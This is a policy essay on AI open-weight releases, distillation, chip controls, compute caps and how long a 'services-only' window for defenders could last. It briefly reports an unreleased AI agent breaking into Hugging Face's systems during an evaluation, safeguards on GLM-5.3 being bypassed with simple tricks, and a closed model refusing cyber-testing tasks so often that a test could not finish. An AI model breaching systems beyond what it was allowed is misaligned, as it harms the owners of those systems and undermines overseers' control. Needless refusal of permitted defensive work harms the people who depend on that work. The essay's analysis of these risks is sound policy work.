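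Rules for companies that host models could have more effect. A government could require hosts that rent access to large models such as Kimi K3 to check their customers and watch for attacks. This would not work as well for smaller models. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, gives the minimum memory to run GLM-5.3 as 217 gigabytes, which two H200 chips can supply. A criminal group that can spend tens of thousands of dollars on hardware could run the model itself.

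### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer can also withhold weights without a rule requiring it. Z.ai did so when it presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. KIberblick reports that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. In the model's documentation, Z.ai wrote that the largest gains were "further up the exploitation chain", meaning in the later steps that turn a flaw into a working attack.

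Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browser flaws, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The new score is close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The Chinese news site ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes the company as saying it added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities. The licence allows anyone to run the model, retrain it and use it commercially. It requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. These are the hosts least likely to help a criminal, and a licence would not deter a criminal.

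The delay moved the release of the weights from 129 to 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two weeks is long enough for a browser that updates weekly to ship two rounds of fixes, but far too short for most hospitals to replace old software. The extra evaluation also did not produce safeguards that held, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them with simple tricks.

The delay is still a useful precedent, because a Chinese laboratory acknowledged that some abilities justify holding weights back. A delay of three or six months would help defenders much more, especially if they could use the model in the meantime. But if Z.ai waited six months and Moonshot did not, people would download Moonshot's model, and Z.ai would lose users for little gain in safety.

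### Rules against distillation

American policy on distillation began with a memo that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed in April 2026. In it he accused foreign organisations "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He also told federal departments to share intelligence with AI companies, help them strengthen their defences and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web pointed out that the memo is a non-binding policy statement.

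In the same week, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would give it the power to sanction them.

Fedasiuk argues that sanctions should target fraud, such as the use of fake accounts, and not distillation. Every AI laboratory distils, and a ban is unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Sanctions for fraud would still miss some cases. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that laboratories can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop than a direct distillation campaign. Fedasiuk expects the best available policy to slow Chinese progress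 but not stop it.

The State Department did sanction five Chinese companies in October, but over an older kind of copying, the theft of AI trade secrets. The companies had links to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of that theft. The judge later threw out the espionage counts and gave him a one-year sentence, according to the Associated Press in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026).

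China rejects this approach. On 9 September its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a ministry spokesperson as saying that China would "take resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext, but the ministry did not say what these would be. American companies do train on text generated by Chinese models, but those models' licences usually permit it, whereas Anthropic's terms do not.

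### Chip export controls

Chip controls slow the development of new open-weight models, and the Commerce Department tightened them with a new rule in November 2026. At the same time, American laboratories were clamping down on access to their models by Chinese developers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on methods that those developers have long relied on.

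The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad.

The effect on the lag can be worked out roughly. Suppose a developer publishes a model every *T* months, and each model matches what closed models could do *L* months before. An ability that closed models have just gained then waits between *L* and *L* + *T* months for an open-weight match, so the average is

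average wait = *L* + *T*/2.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If *L* is two months, stretching *T* from six to 12 months raises the average wait from five to eight months and the longest wait from eight to 14. The real delay could be longer, because a laboratory with fewer chips would probably also build weaker models. It could be shorter if Z.ai, DeepSeek or an American company released models in between.

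Three extra months would be more than any other measure in force seems to offer. But the estimate is for a complete cut-off, and enforcement has been patchy. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3 in violation of the existing controls. The controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, which would weaken the controls over time.

### Security duties for laboratories

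Developers and governments agree more on preventing theft than on closing any other route, but the law requires little protection against it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the hardware they run on, but it doesn't define "adequate" by a standard such as RAND's security levels. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, so a company with weak protection can comply by describing it accurately.

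At the federal level, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. It includes internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of them voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

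Stronger duties would be worth having, but they will do little to lengthen a services-only period as long as open-weight models catch up within months.

### Caps on computing power

No government caps the computing power that developers may use to train a model. In the EU, training a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations triggers duties for the developer but is still allowed. Two proposals would go further, for different purposes.

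Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants something close to a services-only world. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence in one system. He wants governments to "close the gates" to such systems and encourage tools that lack at least one of the three. He proposes a public accounting of computing power, hard caps on its use in training and operation, strict liability for developers who combine all three properties, and regulation that tightens as risk rises. Developers of more limited systems would be shielded from the strict liability, which gives them a commercial reason to stay with tools.

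One objection is that autonomy is much the easiest of the three to add. Someone can turn a general, intelligent tool into an agent by putting it in a loop of about 100 lines of code, and liability would not deter an anonymous person who has downloaded the weights. Aguirre's cap on operation partly answers this, because he would build it into the chips, much like the security features in a phone. Chips that could not join a large cluster without permission would restrain their owners, whatever weights they had. But the cap would not affect chips already sold, and a small cluster would be enough to run one agent.

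The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, proposes a halt. Its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and move all but small groups of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. If the earlier assumption about its training data is right, Kimi K3's training run used about 17 times that limit.

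A fixed cap becomes weaker as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, developers can get ten times as much out of the same cap after

ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years.

To address this, MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, the same erosion would take 5.7 years. The restrictions would also be the most intrusive part of the treaty, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what a researcher is working on.

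A halt of this kind would stop the training of more capable services as well as more capable agents, so it would not create a services-only period for new abilities. It would leave the situation roughly as it is, with agents already on sale and capable weights already public. MIRI would accept that, because the systems it fears are far more capable than today's.

### What an agreement would need

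Any of these measures would work better if the United States and China both adopted it. The nearest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi have agreed their governments will hold. The Chinese ministry mentioned it in the same statement as its threat of countermeasures. The dialogue's agenda is not public, and neither government has proposed limits on weights.

Critics of sanctions fear that they will spoil these talks. But chip controls could also help the talks, since the United States could offer to relax them in return for restraint over open weights. Such a deal would be difficult because the two governments want different things from it. American officials complain mostly about theft and competition, and a Chinese promise to stop distilling Claude would still let Moonshot publish whatever it built on its own.

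### Whether restriction is the right aim

People also disagree about whether governments should try to keep dangerous abilities scarce at all, which is a separate question from whether restrictions would work.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang recommend three kinds of control: governments would track AI chips as they track fissile material, developers would guard the weights of the most advanced models, and AI companies would screen out malicious users as DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whose materials governments have long cooperated to keep from terrorists. Rival states have a common interest in doing the same with AI, even while they compete, because terrorists threaten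 all of them.

They do not expect the same controls to restrain great powers. Between these states, they describe a form of deterrence in which each threatens to sabotage any project that could give another dominance, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Unlike most of the other proposals, this addresses a government that builds agents in secret outside any agreement. But it requires rivals to find the project in time, and it clearly risks war. Sabotage also comes too late once someone has published the weights.

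Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues against non-proliferation in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Uranium stays hard to enrich, but the cost of reaching a given AI ability keeps falling, so a government trying to hold that ability back would have to watch more and more people as the hardware needed shrinks. She proposes that society prepare during "adaptation buffers", the periods between a dangerous ability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to everyone. Preparations could include repairing software or tightening the screening of DNA orders.

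Toner's position is the closest of these to Drexler's hope for a period of preparation, and it does not require anyone to refrain from building agents. Its weakness is that it works only if the buffer is long enough for the danger in question. A browser maker can repair hundreds of flaws in a month, but developing and distributing a vaccine for an engineered virus takes longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up. For such dangers, an advocate of non-proliferation can reply that adaptation may be impossible without a burdensome restriction lasting two years. The two views are more compatible than the title of Toner's essay suggests, since modest restrictions lengthen the buffer.

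The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put much less effort into restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that too many people can build capable models for non-proliferation to succeed without drastic surveillance, and that trying would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failures would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, or defences that work whoever has the technology. In phishing, for example, a request for a polite email about an invoice doesn't show whether the sender is a fraud, but filters on the recipient's mail server can often catch the message, whichever model wrote it.

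A major advantage of resilience is that it still works after a model is leaked, stolen or released abroad. The objection is that it may take too long to build. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that tests models, told reporters that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. If so, everyone needs resilience in the end, but hospitals may need someone to hold attackers back until they have it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the dangers also arrive slowly, because people take years to put new technology to use. That has been true of most businesses, but it is less convincing for cybercrime, where an attacker needs no one's approval to adopt a new tool.

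Clem Delangue makes the strongest claim for openness, that it helps defenders. He heads Hugging Face, the site where most people download open-weight models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, and the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its response. Delangue's argument, as The Next Web reports it, is that a defence which works against one attack can then block millions of others. Papadatos thinks he exaggerates, and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

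SaferAI's own tests give each of them some support. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or risky biology tasks it received, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. A criminal would prefer GLM-5.2, but so might a security team responding to an attack, if the closed model misclassified its work as hacking. Companies with closed models can reduce this problem by verifying defenders and giving them less restricted access, as Anthropic has begun to do. A small hospital in a country where Anthropic does not operate would still depend on open weights.

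Open weights also limit how much control a few companies or one government can have over AI. After the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly use such power to favour friendly companies or deny opponents access. Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have seen the White House framework's rules are the large ones, and that open-source developers were mostly left out. A services-only period would make this worse, because a few providers would decide who could use the most capable AI and for what.

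Published weights protect against that kind of control because no company or president can take them back, which is also what makes them dangerous. Anyone who wants restrictions therefore has to say who would hold the withheld abilities and who would oversee the holders. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule him. It would apply the same limits to restrictions on open-weight models. Such a law could make it easier to trust a delay of a few months before publication. But it would bind only American developers, and the next model to end a services-only period is more likely to come from Moonshot or Z.ai, which are Chinese.

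## How long a window could last

Open-weight releases, distillation, falling costs and theft all operate at once, so the fastest of them determines when outsiders get a given ability. Hospitals and software companies also need time to turn a new service into protection. The calculation below combines these delays. It is an illustration, not a published estimate, and several of its inputs are guesses.

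### A formula for the useful window

The clock starts when a leading developer has a working model and lets defenders use it as a service. The formula uses four lengths of time, all in months:

- *h*: how long the developer then waits before releasing the model to the public
- *L*: how long after that release the fastest route gives outsiders a comparable model
- *A*: how long outsiders need to turn that model into an agent
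- *D*: how long defenders need to put the service to use

The time between the defenders being ready and the first outside agent is

useful window = *h* + *L* + *A* − *D*.

Suppose the developer holds the model for two months and open-weight models match it four months after release, which is within the range of recent lags. *A* is zero, because the leading open-weight models arrive already trained as agents. If defenders need three months, the useful window is

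2 + 4 + 0 − 3 = 3 months.

The first two numbers add up to six months. The only real case gives them some support, since open-weight models took between 4.7 and 6.9 months to match Claude Mythos Preview.

Adding a month to any term moves the result by a month, so the terms with the widest plausible range matter most.

| Term | Range | Useful window |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0 to 6 months | 1 to 7 months |
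| *L* | 2 to 7 months | 1 to 6 months |
| *A* | 0 to 6 months | 3 to 9 months |
| *D* | 1 to 12 months | 5 to −6 months |

*D* varies most because defenders differ so much. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox within a month, while a hospital might need a year to replace an old records system. For that hospital the window would be negative, because agents would become available six months before the repairs were finished.

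If the developer spends the two months of *h* on private testing, defenders start on the day of release, and the window shrinks from three months to one.

*L* is easy to overestimate because the fastest of several uncertain routes tends to take less time than any one of them takes on average. Suppose two independent routes each take either four or eight months, with equal probability. Each takes six months on average, but the faster of the two takes five months on average.

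Defenders can also gain time by starting before the model exists. Toner recommends better forecasting of dangerous abilities for this reason. Some of the preparations she suggests, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack, need no AI. If a forecast lets defenders begin two months early, the three-month window becomes five.

### Three regimes and three kinds of actor

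The length of the window also depends on the rules in force and on who is trying to build an agent. The next table compares a small group that has $10 million, a large company with its own AI laboratory, and a state. Defenders need three months in every case.

Under today's rules, the small group waits a total of six months before it can download the weights. The company that publishes them might have its own comparable model a month earlier, and a state could ask such a company for help.

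In the second regime, the leading developers give their best models only to defenders, while other developers keep publishing weights. Nobody can buy the best models to learn from them, and this is assumed to delay all three actors by three months, half of the roughly six months that distillation might save a laboratory.

The third regime is a binding agreement that also covers open weights and large training runs. The small group has to wait for training costs to fall. If the first model cost $1 billion and costs fall sixfold a year, the wait is 31 months. A company that can hide a $100 million training run waits 15 months. A state that hides a full-sized project doesn't have to wait for costs to fall, so it takes the same eight months as in the second regime. Because the leaders train only services under this regime, each actor also needs an assumed three months to add the skills of an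 agent.

| Regime | Small group | Large company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rules | 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 months | 5 + 0 − 3 = 2 months | 5 + 0 − 3 = 2 months |
| Best models withheld, open releases continue | 9 + 0 − 3 = 6 months | 8 + 0 − 3 = 5 months | 8 + 0 − 3 = 5 months |
| Binding agreement | 31 + 3 − 3 = 31 months | 15 + 3 − 3 = 15 months | 8 + 3 − 3 = 8 months |

The state's figures assume that it doesn't steal the model. If it takes the weights as soon as the leader has them, its window is −3 months in the first two regimes and zero under the agreement.

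A binding agreement delays small groups far more than states. It extends the window for a small group from three months to about two and a half years, but for a state only from two months to eight. Strictly speaking, a services-only window closes when anyone builds an agent, so it lasts only as long as a state needs to build one. Criminals may still wait much longer for an agent, because a government that has one in secret has good reason not to share it.

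The 31-month wait would shrink to 24 months if costs fell tenfold a year, and a public leak would end it immediately.

Withholding the best models has a drawback that the table leaves out. Only selected defenders can use them, so everyone else may take longer to prepare. If an excluded hospital needs six months instead of three, because it has to wait for others to repair the software it uses, a window that lasts three months longer doesn't help it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting the spread of AI in general impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones, and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

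### If the followers become the leaders

The biggest weakness of these estimates is that the lag was measured while the leading companies were building agents. Competitors can study those agents, train on their records and hire the people who made them. If the leaders kept to services, competitors who had made no such promise would have no agents from the leaders to copy, but they would be the first to reach each new level of agent capability, and defenders would have no agents of their own to learn from.

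The formula can still describe this situation if *A* includes the time outsiders need to discover how to train an agent at the new level, rather than copy someone who has done it. *L* still applies as long as the leaders keep improving their services, because outsiders still need time to match the underlying models. If the discovery took nine months, the three-month window would become 12 months.

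Nine months is probably too long for agents not far beyond today's. Z.ai and Moonshot already train models on long tasks and have published much of the software they use. Discovering how to build more capable agents could be harder. Epoch AI describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows the others that it can be done, and they work hard to reproduce it. If the leading laboratories never build the agent, the others won't have that proof. Still, a service that finds flaws no human expert could find would be a strong hint that an agent with the same ability is possible.

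Observers disagree about how well followers would do alone. The commentary *America First* describes a simplified view in which American laboratories advance the frontier and Chinese laboratories distil the American models and publish the results. Laboratories that depend on the frontier in this way can race to keep up with it but can't necessarily pass it. If this view is right, restraint by the leaders would also hold back the followers.

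Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation, but it also credits them with "world-class talent" and says that a shortage of computing power holds them back. It campaigns for chip controls, so it has a reason to emphasise computing power, but no obvious reason to flatter its competitors. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) also concludes that China's open approach lets its laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite this shortage. DeepSeek's success in training a model to reason without examples from a teacher also suggests that these laboratories can innovate on their own. During a services-only period, followers would most likely slow down but keep advancing.

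*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar problem with two countries, one about six months behind the other. The follower advances partly through its own work and partly through knowledge that spreads from the leader. If it overtakes the leader, that spread stops. The paper defines the catch-up time as the number of months the leader could halt completely and still be ahead.

A simpler version shows what this depends on. If the follower is *G* months behind and moves at a fraction *s* of the leader's usual speed once it has nobody to copy, then

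catch-up time = *G* / *s*.

A follower that is six months behind and advances at the leader's old speed catches up in six months. At half that speed it takes a year, and at a quarter, two years. In the paper's fuller model, the catch-up time also depends on the date, because computing power grows.

If the leaders stopped work on agents, they might have between six months and two years before their competitors had the best agents in the world. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that a country that restrains itself alone exposes itself to a rival that does not, and that fear of falling behind limits what its government will do. The leaders would expect to be overtaken, so they would probably give up their restraint before it happened. A services-only window could then end because the leaders broke their promise, before any outsider had built an agent.

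A longer window might also make the eventual agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a 2024 forum post, argues that better AI planning tools would act as an accelerant once agents arrive. Someone who built the first agent after five years of services could connect it to planners that had been improving all that time. The post suggests that, since people are going to build agents anyway, it might be wiser to speed up work on agents and slow down work on the tools, so that agents arrive while the tools are still weak.

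This is a serious argument against a window that nobody uses to prepare. But better tools also help people repair software, detect outbreaks and test new AI systems. Introducing agents sooner would sacrifice some of that preparation for a smaller jump when they arrived. That makes sense only if preparation does very little, and the Firefox case suggests that it can do a lot where the defenders are well organised.

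### Whether a service lead would be enough

If a services-only window lasts only months, defenders will eventually have to live alongside agents. They would then depend on a service lead.

Drexler thinks defenders who had prepared as he proposed could manage this, even though people are slower than machines. Automated systems could respond to an attack at machine speed, while people chose the overall strategy at their own pace from plans that AI had drawn up.

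Some defences would hold even against a cleverer attacker. Drexler points to operating systems with mathematically proven security, such as seL4. Experts must do a great deal of work to write such proofs, but in AI Prospects he expects AI to write programs and their proofs together, and a computer can check each proof. Greater skill at finding flaws would not help an attacker with the kinds of flaw the proof rules out. Attackers can still trick employees into giving away their passwords, so the proofs protect the software more than the organisation that uses it.

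Rival states will not trust each other's claims to be building only defences, so he also suggests letting each side inspect specific facts about the other's systems while the rest stays secret. The tools for this include automatic redaction, limits on questions and permissions that need several parties' consent. Analysts could work out such plans now, without their governments' endorsement, so that one is ready if leaders change course late.

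#### Whether agents would overtake services

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo agrees that services may come well before a single superhuman agent, but expects agents to overtake those services. He thinks agents will have a more efficient internal structure and will work harder at improving themselves. His overall objection is that very powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

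If he is right, a service lead is temporary. Suppose services start six months ahead, but agents improve 25% faster. After *t* months, services have reached 6 + *t* and agents 1.25*t*, both in months of service progress. Agents draw level when

6 + *t* = 1.25*t*, so *t* = 24 months.

Drexler answers that whatever connects an agent's abilities inside one system can also connect separate services, and that most tasks divide naturally into parts. Ngo doubts this. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. The history of machine learning mostly supports Ngo's view, because systems trained as a whole have often beaten systems that people assembled from parts. But defenders don't have to match agents at everything. A service that checks software, for example, only has to be better at finding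 flaws than the agents attacking that software.

Ngo also warns against relying on worldwide coordination to stop people building open-ended agents, because "humans are generally bad at it". The service lead therefore matters more, because it does not depend on coordination succeeding.

#### Whether preparation would have time to work

Other readers of Drexler's report questioned his "unopposed preparation". They asked why someone wouldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and so get an agent almost as soon as the services existed. Defenders of the idea replied that two bounded services joined this way are still easier to control than a single agent with its own long-term goals, since a person can read the plan before anything happens. That is a good answer for careful users, but a malicious user will skip the reading, which makes *A* close to zero.

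The way developers now build AI further shortens the time to prepare. Companies train one general model and adapt it to many tasks, whereas Drexler's report gave many readers the impression that developers would automate one task after another, with a separate system for each. If the general model costs $10 billion and each adaptation costs $10 million, the first job costs $10.01 billion, but the next hundred cost only $1 billion in total. Many abilities can therefore arrive at nearly the same time, and defenders would have to prepare for them all at once. A flaw in the shared model could also weaken many of the defenders' services together. But only a few companies can afford to train the best general models, which makes it easier for governments to supervise them.

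*Agreements Have a Clock* also has to assume an answer to this question. In its baseline, the dangerous period ends when the first country reaches the final stage of AI development. In an alternative version, each country's AI keeps creating risk until that country reaches that stage too. The paper calls the baseline a substantive assumption, not a result of the model. Drexler's case depends on a similar assumption, because the leader's services have to make everyone else's later agents manageable.

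#### Uneven development

One country could also get too far ahead. Critics of Drexler gave the example of the United States discovering much better AI hardware and keeping it secret. Even if the best software leaked, only the United States could run it, and other countries' defences would no longer deter it. A lead in AI services reassures people only if they trust whoever has it. American hospitals might welcome an American lead, but the Chinese government would see a threat and have more reason to build agents in secret.

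The lead would also vary among defenders, because a clinic that can't get the best closed service would have to defend against the attacker's agent with whatever open-weight model it can run.

#### Attackers who need one success

A defender has to protect every hospital, while a ransomware gang needs only one that is unprotected. Suppose a service finds a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and half of the remaining hospitals install the repair every two months. The number still exposed after *t* months is

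1,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/2).

If agents that can exploit the flaw appear after six months, 125 hospitals are still open to attack, and if they appear after a year, about 16 are. A more capable service might find the flaw earlier or write a better repair, but hospitals won't install the repair any faster unless somebody also changes how they maintain their computers.

Whether this counts as failure depends on what the lead is for. Drexler's plan was meant to keep superintelligent agents from taking over the world, and it could still do that even if some hospitals lost data to criminals every month. An engineered pandemic is different because a single release could be catastrophic.

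Toner considers the idea that defenders could always use the newest models against attacks that use older ones, such as using GPT-6 to defend against hacking with GPT-5. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, as part of a larger effort to adapt. But someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive together. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

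#### What defenders give up by keeping to services

An agreement to use only services could weaken the defenders who comply with it. Installing repairs across thousands of machines is long work with many steps and small surprises, which agents handle well. If a person has to approve each step because a hospital has promised not to use agents, *D* grows. An increase from three months to six would eliminate the three-month window that exists under today's rules.

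Drexler's definition of a service avoids much of this problem because it allows an agent that repairs one hospital's network and then stops. A service lead in which defenders have such agents looks more achievable than a window in which nobody has them. That lead is most likely to be enough for software that a competent team can update within weeks. It is least likely to be enough for old hospital systems and new diseases, where better AI cannot remove most of the delay.
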